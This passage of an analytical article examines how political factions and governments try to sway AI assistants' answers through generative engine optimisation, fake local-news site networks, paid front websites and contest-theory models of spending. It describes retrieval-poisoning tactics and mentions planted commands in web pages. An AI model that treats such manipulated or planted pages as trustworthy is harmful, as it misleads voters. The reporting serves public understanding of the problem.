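# How opposing factions compete to shape what AI assistants say on divisive questions

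## How an assistant's answer becomes something to compete for

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude political and moral questions as well as practical ones. When a question divides the public, groups on each side have a reason to want the answer to favor their side, and some already spend money and effort on influencing it. A *faction* is a coalition of such groups that wants assistants to lean one way on a divisive question. A *lab* is a company that builds an assistant and sets the rules for its answers. Few researchers have directly studied how factions compete over these answers. Most of the relevant research comes from the economics of lobbying, the game theory of search ranking and tests of particular assistants.

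Shortly before the elections of November 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district care about affordability. The seat was one of those that could decide which party controlled the House. ChatGPT placed the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", as Huo reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). Judging the candidates by their voting records instead might have put someone else first. McCann's supporters gain if ChatGPT keeps judging candidates by their published plans. His opponent's supporters gain if they publish a longer plan, or if ChatGPT starts to mention what McCann's plan would cost. The two sides would be competing over a few lines of text, but those lines may be most of what a voter reads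 about the race. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes several voters who rely on chatbots for lesser races that get little press coverage.

### The steps behind an answer

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that a lab trains to predict text using a very large body of writing. That writing gives the model its habits of phrasing and most of what it can state without looking anything up. The lab chooses the writing, but people outside the lab wrote nearly all of it. Those who publish a great deal on a subject, or who can stop others from publishing, therefore influence what the model learns. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on language models and politics, cites research that found a stronger pro-regime bias in replies to prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Control of the national press is a plausible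 cause. New writing can influence an assistant this way only after the lab trains a model again, so the process is slow.

The lab then trains the model on people's ratings of sample replies and on written rules about how it should behave. It also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Labs have different aims. According to the same primer, Anthropic seeks political even-handedness, OpenAI wants ChatGPT free of political bias and pursues this mainly through objectivity, and Google's Gemini has been more reluctant than other models to discuss political figures and elections. Each person who rates replies has a small influence. Everyone else has to pressure the lab through lawmakers, customers or the press. For instance, the Office of Rep. Lawler complained in a letter to the US administration that AI models draw on Reddit, Wikipedia,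 YouTube and Yelp, where "anyone with an opinion can shape the narrative". Outsiders can seldom tell whether such pressure has changed anything. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

Many questions then trigger *retrieval*, in which an assistant searches for pages and reads them before answering. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The model turns the user's question into several search queries, a search engine returns the highest-ranked pages for each, and the system condenses those pages into summaries. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the system first gathers candidates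 with a quick method such as keyword matching, then orders them by a finer measure such as closeness of meaning, and keeps a fixed number from the top. A page just below the cut-off contributes nothing to the answer, but a small gain in its score can bring it in.

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence this step. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, put a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign site. Chatbots had given only basic information about him before, but their later replies connected his personal history with his policy goals. Marketers use the term *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) for writing or altering web pages so that assistants retrieve, cite or repeat them.

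Publishers can also affect what assistants retrieve by withholding their work. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries in December 2025 to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews (the summaries above the links) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that the other two both used regularly, including the BBC, Reuters, CNN and *Nature*. All 21 had blocked the crawler that Google uses to collect material for Gemini. Blocking it lets a publisher keep control of its work, but also leaves more room in Gemini's answers for other sources.

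The model writes a reply from the retrieved material and adds citations. Outsiders can influence the reply's order, length and wording through the text of the retrieved pages. Wen and colleagues divide optimised text into a part that makes the system more likely to retrieve the page and a part that changes how the model describes or ranks the subject once it has the page. The second part may be a well-sourced statistic or, at the dishonest end, a planted command to always recommend a certain product. Sometimes one page is enough to change the answer. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made the claim.

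A lack of published material about a candidate also affects the answer. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR followed as he filled in his ballot, asked ChatGPT about immigration in his state's Senate race. The reply listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It reported less detailed material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and declined to assign her standard Democratic views without evidence. That choice was defensible, but it gave the better-documented candidate most of the space. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly cautions that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. The user also has some influence on the reply. Batista warned that a chatbot may pick out material that reinforces the way a voter already leans, in which case part of the answer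 is outside any faction's control.

Finally, an assistant may decline to answer. Johnson recalled that ChatGPT had earlier flatly refused to answer a political question. In September 2026 it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but would not tell him how to vote. The marketing platform Evertune found similar behavior in a study that the Washington news outlet NOTUS describes in *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. Chatbots would not endorse a candidate or predict a winner, but they did describe candidates' platforms. In those descriptions, Senator Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled issue pages gave him an advantage in citations over his Republican opponent. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study, and both marketing platforms and public relations firms profit from the conclusion that campaigns should improve their pages,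 though the West Virginia exchange suggests the same conclusion.

If an assistant refuses to recommend a candidate, a voter can still ask it who has the better plan for rents. The lab decides which of these questions the assistant will answer, and it may face outside pressure over that decision. *LLM Civic Discourse* mentions that leading civil society figures have raised the prospect of laws forbidding language models to discuss controversial subjects such as abortion.

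### One reply in place of ten links

A conventional search page shows about ten links, so the reader can see rival sources by name and choose which to open. An assistant's user gets one text, and the assistant has already chosen what to include. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) points out that established measures of diversity suit ranked lists and do not apply directly to a single composed response, so judging these responses requires different measures.

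AI assistants draw on at least as many sources as a user would find on the first page of search results. Grossman and colleagues found an average of 9.2 sources for AI Overviews and 9.7 for Gemini, against 8.8 for the first page of ordinary search. But an AI Overview shows only three of its sources until the reader clicks for more, and few readers do. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites Pew research in which an AI summary halved the rate at which people followed links.

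The three Google systems also draw on different sources. Any two of them had on average only 11 to 18% of their combined sources in common. The top source came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. This makes it easier for a faction that owns no famous site to compete. On political questions, source quality declined less than those figures might suggest. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated challengers were known for, sites with doubtful credibility ratings made up 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The ratings cover about half of the sources.

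Wen and colleagues argue that the reader also loses contestability, the capacity to understand and challenge how a recommendation came about. They say citations don't restore it, even though readers can open them as they would search results, because citations show only the pages that were selected. This is true, although search engines don't explain their rankings either. The more practical difference is that a search user can see lower-ranked results by turning to the second page, which an assistant doesn't offer.

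### What the factions compete for

In economics, a *contest* is a game in which rivals spend resources they do not get back, and spending more raises a rival's chance of winning or share of the prize. Unlike a losing bidder in an ordinary auction, who keeps the money, a faction that commissions forty articles on housing costs has paid for them even if no assistant ever cites one. Rivals' efforts can also cancel out. If two factions double their output and the assistant's answer doesn't change, both have spent more for no gain, but neither can safely stop while the other keeps publishing.

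Readers may still benefit from this spending. Wen and colleagues observe that honest and dishonest optimisers pursue the same objective but accept different limits. Honest ones clarify facts and add real citations, while dishonest ones invent statistics and endorsements. If both sides publish clear and true accounts of their plans, voters end up better informed, whichever side comes first in the reply. But Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, described to Huo a "competition for curation" in which opposition researchers also try to ensure that damaging information about candidates comes up.

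Some of what factions compete for is all or nothing. Only one candidate can come first when an assistant is asked who cares most about affordability, and a source is either among the three that an AI Overview displays or left out. Factions also compete for a larger share of an answer. When NOTUS asked ChatGPT about the record on crime of Roy Cooper, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in North Carolina, the reply gave one clause to critics who call him soft on crime and another to supporters who point to circumstances such as overcrowding during the pandemic. But space alone is a poor measure of success. After telling Claude that it cared about affordability, NOTUS asked which potential presidential candidate cared most. The reply gave the most space to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, but included a passage on his "problem" with the issue, citing homelessness and the high cost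 of living in his state.

The same question does not always bring the same reply, so when many people ask it, factions compete for a share of the answers rather than all or nothing. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice under the same conditions and compared the two lists of sources on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Ordinary search scored 0.78, AI Overviews 0.66 and Gemini 0.46. When small edits to a query changed the sources, the wording of the summary tended to change too. In a small test of 30 questions and their paraphrases, Wen and colleagues found that the Gemini models cited a different set of sites after every paraphrase. A faction therefore cannot guarantee itself first place, but it can win first place more often, which over thousands of voters gives it a larger share of the answers. Grossman and colleagues take the instability as a reason to doubt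 that optimisation is reliable. That is a good reason for a single shop or candidate with one page, but it matters less to a faction that has many pages and cares about the average over many readers.

### Disputes over values and disputes over facts

Some questions would still divide people even if everyone agreed on the evidence. Whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on what its citizens owe to strangers and to each other, which no study can settle. People are also divided over questions that evidence can settle, at least in principle, such as whether a rent cap reduced building in a given city or whether a candidate voted for a certain bill.

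Factions' spending does different harm on factual questions than on questions of values. A factual question has a right answer regardless of what the factions publish, so an assistant that gives both sides equal room is partly wrong whenever the evidence favours one of them. On questions of values, which have no such answer, spending can distort how much of a hearing each side gets, and a lab can even that out with little loss of accuracy.

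Assistants do not reliably observe the distinction. Grossman and colleagues' test included 1,000 debate-style questions, such as whether armies should use robots and whether immigration laws need reform. The AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini's replies. Some of these answers may have given both sides further down, but the opening word probably matters more to a faction than anything below it. Another question, whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, belongs to both kinds. How much meat production adds to warming is a matter of evidence, but whether to restrict consumption is not, so a good reply could state the first plainly and leave the second open. The Michigan question is also mixed. Public records can show who published a plan and who voted for what, but the part about "care" requires a judgement about priorities.

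Factions also have a reason to fight over this sorting. A faction with weak evidence does better if the lab treats its subject as a matter of opinion and gives both sides equal room. One with strong evidence on part of an issue would like the lab to treat the whole issue as settled. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites research in which training models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias, and concludes that attempts to build unbiased models could make them somewhat less truthful. The accurate answers to the questions the researchers tested may have favoured one side, or the statements they took as true may themselves have been biased. A lab can find out which only by going through the questions one at a time.

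## Who competes, what they spend and what an answer is worth

American campaign groups began trying to influence chatbots' answers in 2025 and 2026, mostly without knowing what would work. About six months before the November 2026 elections, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen political strategists and found few groups that would admit to trying. One was American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that collects damaging material on Republican candidates. In 2025 it began a serious effort to publish that material in a form that chatbots can search easily. Its president, Pat Dennis, said that nobody had yet written a playbook and that many groups therefore did nothing.

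Republicans were interested but had less work to point to. One national Republican operative compared the field to a space race in which nobody had launched a rocket. Joanna Rodriguez of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, told NOTUS that any campaign that ignored chatbots risked falling behind. Some strategists suspected that other organisations were already working on this in secret. Democratic groups dominate the public record, perhaps partly because they were more willing to talk.

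Two former chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built Caucus AI, which records what ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company) tell users about candidates in each state, and the sources those assistants use. In June 2026 the Run for Something Action Fund, a progressive group that recruits young candidates, launched a similar tool called CampSight. It checks a candidate's website and entries on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and recommends changes.

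Dustin Lloyd, the Missouri candidate, was following a CampSight report when he added questions and answers to his campaign site. According to The New York Times, a chatbot asked about the primary first recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses, but switched to Lloyd after his edits. This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison and the chatbot's replies vary anyway, but the effect is plausible because there was so little else to read about the race. Edits can also work quickly. In a test by Caucus AI, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

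Consultants sell more ambitious plans. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a presentation that Visigent, an Austin, Texas, firm, prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, material for YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on prominent sites that the assistants already cite. It would then track the assistants' replies and keep changing the content until the replies reflected Minogue's platform. Reuters did not learn whether his campaign accepted. Fees range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for consulting and paid media. A campaign in a competitive race for governor can easily afford these fees, but a candidate for a state legislature usually cannot.

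### The network of 37 sites

When ChatGPT credited Sean McCann with the most detailed affordability plan, it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local newspaper. When Huo examined the site, it had published 16 stories, all about McCann. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified it as part of a group of 37 websites. Ten of these pose as local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. The other 27 promote candidates for federal, state and local office, mostly Democrats, and a few for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

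The sites look independent but probably have one operator. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary of the NPR investigation, someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September 2026 and registered all but one of them within eight minutes. Articles then appeared in batches, which suggested to VisionHeight that the operator had used AI to write them. The term *false identities* covers cases like this, where many sites or accounts look independent but have one operator.

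The operator also designed the sites for machines. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' crawlers. Many articles are written as questions and answers, with the questions phrased much as a voter would type them into a chatbot. Every site also has a plain-text file that lists its articles for language models, which most websites lack.

On 22 and 23 October, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's ordinary search. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 replies, 17 of which cited a site posing as a local news outlet and two of which cited state-level sites. When asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, it cited a site called the Wolverine State Report every time. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions. Google's first page of results and its AI Overviews did not include the sites either.

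NPR ran each question only once. Even if the questions had been a random sample of what voters ask, 19 out of 37 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 67%. The sample was probably not random, since at least some questions concerned candidates whom the network promoted, so the result cannot show how often voters nationwide came across these sites. It does show that a new network could become a regular source for ChatGPT in little more than five weeks. After OpenAI had responded to NPR's findings, NPR asked one question five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but did not always describe McCann's plan as the most detailed, so the operator influenced the choice of source more reliably than the wording.

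Google may have done better partly because of when NPR ran its test. In early October, at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and acted swiftly. If it acted before the test, Google had already removed some of the network from the systems that NPR compared with ChatGPT.

Nobody has established who paid for the sites. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the sites promoted. McCann and several Democratic political action committees did not reply to NPR. An enthusiastic supporter could have afforded it, since 37 domain names cost a few hundred dollars and AI can write the articles for very little. Most of the sites were open about their partisanship and linked to sources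 such as congressional voting records. The deception NPR documented was mainly that the sites posed as news outlets and hid their connection to one another.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Governments, including Russia's, also compete over assistants' answers. Israel's campaign in the United States is better documented than most, because American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length, registered his firm Clock Tower X in September 2025. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reports that the first contract was worth $6 million. Most of the contract covered ordinary media work, such as at least 50 million views of paid content a month and material aimed at young people, but it also called for "websites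 and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, simulated which material assistants would be most likely to retrieve. The team wrote websites to match, then built an imitation AI platform and checked whether it drew on the sites. They concluded that assistants favour text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Axios counted nine sites in April 2026. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counted at least 11, including one on American and Israeli economic cooperation, one on law and two that present themselves as fact-checkers. Each site carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. That makes the campaign more open than the 37-site network, but The Intercept's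 *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, follow the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to find it.

Payments to Clock Tower X grew quickly, and by May 2026 it had received more than $15 million through Havas, an international media company that works for the Israeli state. In a June filing with the US Justice Department, Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed seven further monthly payments of $4.5 million each, from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million, the sum of the two amounts.

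Only part of that money can have gone into influencing chatbots. The June filing labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising" and does not list work on assistants separately. The Intercept traced about $6 million of the earlier money to a company that sends AI-written text messages to Americans, just under $5 million to a firm that does media placement, consulting, polling and advertising, and over $500,000 to advertisements with a conservative media group. Subtracting these from $15 million leaves about $3.5 million for everything else, including the websites. This is a rough estimate, because some of the consulting money may also have paid for writing the websites. A few million dollars is still far more than any American campaign is known to have spent on chatbots in 2026.

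Tests of the sites' influence have had mixed results. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, and ChatGPT cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. But when Drop Site News asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and gave one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites. The assistants differ in how they search, and the tests took place months apart. Parscale's team told Axios that the sites were succeeding but would not release its data.

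A second Israeli campaign cost far less. Piro, an American advertising agency, set up the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 articles in under a month, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Some have titles that a user might type into a chatbot, such as "Is there a starvation policy in Gaza?" Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* puts the budget at $100,000, or less than $1,000 per article. CTech reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute, but Novara Media found no citations when it ran similar tests. The evidence that this campaign reached assistants is about as good as the evidence for Clock Tower X's sites. Neither set of tests shows that a cited page changed the substance of an answer.

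### What one person can achieve

Ben Torres Ezrick, who has held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, wanted a single place where voters could look up candidates. He used AI agents to gather profiles of thousands of them from the web, and published the profiles as the Ballot Brief. He meant the site for chatbots as well as people, and he needed little to become a main source. The Washington Post found factual errors on the site but did not describe it as partisan.

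*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes a test the Post ran with the data firm Promptwatch. The newspaper gave chatbots from six companies an address in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties and asked for a voter's guide listing every race and the candidates' positions on the biggest issues. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, more often than any other source in September. Copilot cited it in 75%. By Ezrick's own count, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

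Errors on The Ballot Brief reached voters. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. The site also merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one person. A smaller site, myvotega.com, did similar damage in Georgia by putting a county in the wrong congressional district. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) quotes that site's operator, who was surprised that ChatGPT had relied on him and described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Neither site's operator appears to have been trying to favour a side, but a faction could have done so by publishing a similar site and choosing what to leave out.

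Ezrick succeeded partly because faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, a competitor with about 90 staff, had been blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia's chief executive told the Post that Ballotpedia had lifted the block in the week before the article appeared. In the same week the Post gave its findings to OpenAI, and in a second round of tests ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in only 4% of answers. OpenAI says that it acts when others bring problems to its attention, so it may well have demoted the site. Ballotpedia's return could also have pushed the Ballot Brief down, and the two causes cannot be separated using the published figures. Claude, which had relied on established guides from nonprofits in the first round, began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second. Anthropic did not explain the change.

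A faction can gain a strong position in an assistant's answers cheaply, but it can also lose that position easily. A campaign that pays for an advantage in September cannot count on keeping it until November, so it has to lower what it is willing to pay.

### Putting a value on a favourable answer

A faction's *stake*, written V, is what a fully favourable answer is worth to it, in the same units as its spending. In an election, V is roughly the number of voters who ask, times the share whose choice the answer changes, times what the faction would pay for each vote gained. None of these quantities is known with any precision.

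Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. With roughly 240 million eligible voters, that would be 60 million people. Schaul and Duncan report that a survey by the same organisation found two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Caucus AI estimated in July that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from chatbots or from the AI summaries on search pages. But Evertune, the marketing platform whose study NOTUS obtained, estimated only 650,000 political prompts a week. At that rate, 60 million people would need about 92 weeks to ask one question each. The weekly rate may have risen sharply near the election, or Evertune may have defined political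 prompts narrowly. Survey respondents may also have counted AI summaries they had not asked for.

Two recent experiments suggest how far an AI system can move opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued covertly against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

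These results give a range for what a favourable answer could be worth in one House race. Suppose that 300,000 people vote, that a quarter of them ask an assistant about the candidates, and that the campaign would pay $100 for each additional vote. If a favourable answer persuaded 1% of the 75,000 who ask, it would bring 750 votes, worth $75,000. If it persuaded 21%, it would bring 15,750 votes, worth about $1.6 million. The lower figure is similar to a few months of a consultant's fees, which might explain why some campaigns buy these services and many do not. A party might pay many times $100 per vote in a race that could decide control of the House, but additional votes in a safe seat would be worth almost nothing.

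The stake in most races is probably closer to the lower figure. The 21 points came from a conversation in which the chatbot set out to persuade, and labs do not let campaigns instruct their assistants to do that. A faction that works through web pages can influence only some of the material the assistant uses in its reply. Even the 1 point came from a chatbot that researchers controlled and that kept returning to the subject for eight weeks. But opinions on an economic policy may be firmer than opinions about a candidate for county office whom the voter has never heard of, so a single answer could count for more in a county race.

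Neither experiment measured how much a slanted source changes an ordinary answer, or how that answer changes a vote in a real election. Neither tested what happens when a rival faction's material appears in the same reply, as it usually does in a contest. Donating at least costs money, unlike answering a survey, but people who give to a charity or cause after a conversation have not necessarily changed their minds about a divisive question.

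A government's stake is even harder to express in votes. Israel wants to recover support among Americans, and a shift in opinion could affect billions of dollars in military aid. The Intercept reports that Israel raised its public diplomacy budget from $150 million in 2025 to $730 million in 2026. The budget indicates how much the government values opinion abroad, but not how much of that value it assigns to AI assistants.

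### Why coalitions spend less than their joint stake

The estimates so far treat a faction as if it had one budget, but a favourable answer benefits every member, whether or not that member paid for it. If assistants begin to describe rent caps as harmful, every landlords' association in the country gains, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the cost to the others. Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups often fail to act on a common interest unless they can compel members to contribute or reward those who do. He also argued that small groups, or groups with one especially interested member, manage better.

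Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, in *Rent-Seeking for Pure Public Goods* (1990), analysed the problem as a contest between groups. In a simple version of their model, two factions each have ten members, and a fully favourable answer is worth $100,000 to each member, or $1 million to each faction. Each faction's share of favourable answers equals its share of total spending. Each faction would spend $250,000 if it decided as a single body, but only $25,000 in total if its members decided separately.

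They stop at $25,000 because a member who adds one more dollar at that point just breaks even. With $25,000 on each side, an additional dollar raises the faction's share of answers by one part in 100,000, which is worth $1 to a member with $100,000 at stake. The same increase is worth $10 to the faction as a whole, but the other $9 goes to members who did not pay. The number of members does not affect the amount spent, so a faction with forty such members would also spend $25,000, even though its joint stake would be $4 million.

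Members rarely have equal stakes. Baik showed in *Effort Levels in Contests* (1993) that when stakes differ, and each additional dollar costs a member the same as the last, only the member with the most at stake pays. Suppose one member of faction A values the answer at $600,000 and the other nine share the remaining $400,000, while each of faction B's ten members still values it at $100,000. Each faction's total stake is still $1 million, but A now spends six times as much as B.

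| How the factions decide | A spends | B spends | A's share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each faction acts as a single body | $250,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| Members decide separately, all with equal stakes | $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Members decide separately, one member of A has $600,000 at stake | $73,500 | $12,200 | 86% |

These amounts were calculated from the standard model, using invented stakes. They suggest that an assistant's answers may follow the faction with the most concentrated interest, even if many more people stand to gain on the other side. For example, a large company that opposes a regulation could outspend the public, even if the public's combined stake is greater.

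A larger faction can have an advantage when each extra hour of work is harder to give than the last. A volunteer may be glad to spend an evening improving pages about a cause but resent giving up a month, so a faction gets more done by spreading the work. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray found that larger groups can be more effective in this case, especially when the prize benefits all members alike. If the burden on each member rises with the square of their effort, a faction with four times as many members as its rival, each with the same stake, produces twice the total effort and wins two thirds of the answers. Its members still do less than would be best for them jointly. The model fits work that many people can share in small pieces, such as writing Reddit posts, better than it fits hiring a consultant.

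The campaigns of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Israel's government had by far the largest documented budget, and it can pay from taxes without persuading each supporter of Israel to contribute. A candidate who rewrites a campaign site also keeps much of the benefit, but the benefit of an argument that helps a whole party is shared among its candidates. Evertune found that chatbots gave a coherent account of the Republican economic programme but a fragmented one of the Democratic programme, possibly because no single Democratic candidate gains enough from a common message to pay for it. But Republicans face the same difficulty, so their advantage needs some further explanation, such as closer agreement within the party or more consistent press coverage.

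Free-riding cannot be the only reason for low spending, because the strategists who spoke to NOTUS were also unsure what worked and had voters to contact in the meantime. Their uncertainty should fade as tracking tools improve, but the incentive to let others pay will remain. A faction can sometimes overcome that incentive by giving the job to a party committee or trade association that already collects dues. Where one person can build a leading source with a few AI agents, a faction needs only one member who cares enough to do it.

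## A basic model of the contest

Suppose that two factions want opposite answers to the same question. Faction 1 spends x1 on articles, optimised pages and other work meant to influence an assistant, and faction 2 spends x2. Economists use the term *contest success function* for a formula that turns these amounts into each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), on groups that spend money to win favours from governments:

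p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r)

Here p1 is faction 1's chance or share, and p2 = 1 − p1 is faction 2's. Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the formula allows both readings. For an assistant, p1 can be the probability that faction 1's candidate comes first in a single reply, or the share of replies that favour faction 1 across thousands of users.

The exponent r, the contest's *decisiveness*, determines how much a lead in spending increases a faction's share of the answers. If faction 1 spends three times as much as faction 2, it gets 63% of the answers when r is 0.5, 75% when r is 1 and 90% when r is 2. At r = 1, each side's share of the answers equals its share of total spending, as in the earlier example of coalitions with ten members each. For any given r, only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so forty articles against twenty have the same effect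 as 4,000 against 2,000.

### How much each faction spends

Faction 1, whose stake is V1, chooses x1 to make V1·p1 − x1 as large as possible, and it stops spending when one more dollar would bring in exactly one dollar of expected value. Under Tullock's formula, an additional dollar raises p1 by r·p1·p2/x1. Multiplying this by V1 and setting the result equal to 1 gives faction 1's spending, and the same steps give faction 2's:

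x1 = r·V1·p1·p2 and x2 = r·V2·p1·p2

When both equations hold, neither faction can do better by changing its own spending alone, which is what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by the second leaves x1/x2 = V1/V2, so the factions' spending stands in the same ratio as their stakes. Putting that ratio back into Tullock's formula gives the answer in terms of the stakes:

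p1 = V1^r / (V1^r + V2^r)

For example, suppose the answer is worth $200,000 to faction 1 and $100,000 to faction 2. At r = 1, faction 1 spends $44,400, faction 2 spends $22,200, and faction 1 gets 67% of the answers. At r = 0.5, they spend $24,300 and $12,100, and faction 1's share falls to 59%. Lower decisiveness splits the answers more evenly and makes the contest less wasteful, because each faction gains less from outspending the other.

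Factions with equal stakes each spend r/4 of what the answer is worth to them, or a quarter at r = 1. Real interest groups often spend far less. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2024) discusses this as "Tullock's Puzzle", the observation that lobbying budgets are small relative to the consequences of government decisions. Free-riding is a standard explanation, but low decisiveness would also keep budgets small, since groups have little reason to spend money if they don't expect it to change the outcome much.

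### When the higher spender always wins

The equilibrium exists only if neither faction would rather spend nothing. Faction 2's expected gain, after subtracting its costs, is V2·p2·(1 − r·p1). When faction 1 has the larger stake, this stays at or above zero as long as

r ≤ 1 + (V2/V1)^r

*Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Nti 1999) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium in which neither faction randomises its spending. The condition always holds when r is 1 or less. With equal stakes it holds for r up to 2, but with stakes of two to one the limit is about 1.38. Above the limit, faction 2 would lose money by spending what this equilibrium requires, and at least one side has to randomise its spending so that the other cannot plan around it. *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* (Ewerhart 2017) proves that there is still only one equilibrium for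 any r up to 2.

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the higher spender wins everything and the loser still pays. No fixed pair of amounts is stable. If faction 2 planned to spend 50, faction 1 would spend slightly more, and faction 2 would then either go higher or give up. With stakes of 200 and 100, faction 1 picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. Faction 2 spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks an amount the same way.

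| Contest | Faction 1 spends | Faction 2 spends | p1 | Faction 1's net gain | Faction 2's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 0.59 | 92.9 | 29.3 |
| r = 1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 0.67 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| All-pay auction | 50 on average | 25 on average | 0.75 | 100 | 0 |

Faction 2 gains nothing on average from the all-pay auction. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* cites earlier work showing more generally that when one player values a single prize more than everyone else does, only that player can expect a gain. A poorer faction therefore has good reason to leave a highly decisive contest. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) review work that uses such differences in stakes to explain why only a few groups lobby actively.

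Retrieval for a single query is somewhat like an all-pay auction, because every faction puts effort into its pages but only those above the cut-off are used. Across many users, the contest is less decisive. The sources vary from one query to the next, so the faction with slightly weaker pages still wins some of the time.

### Why spending might work this way

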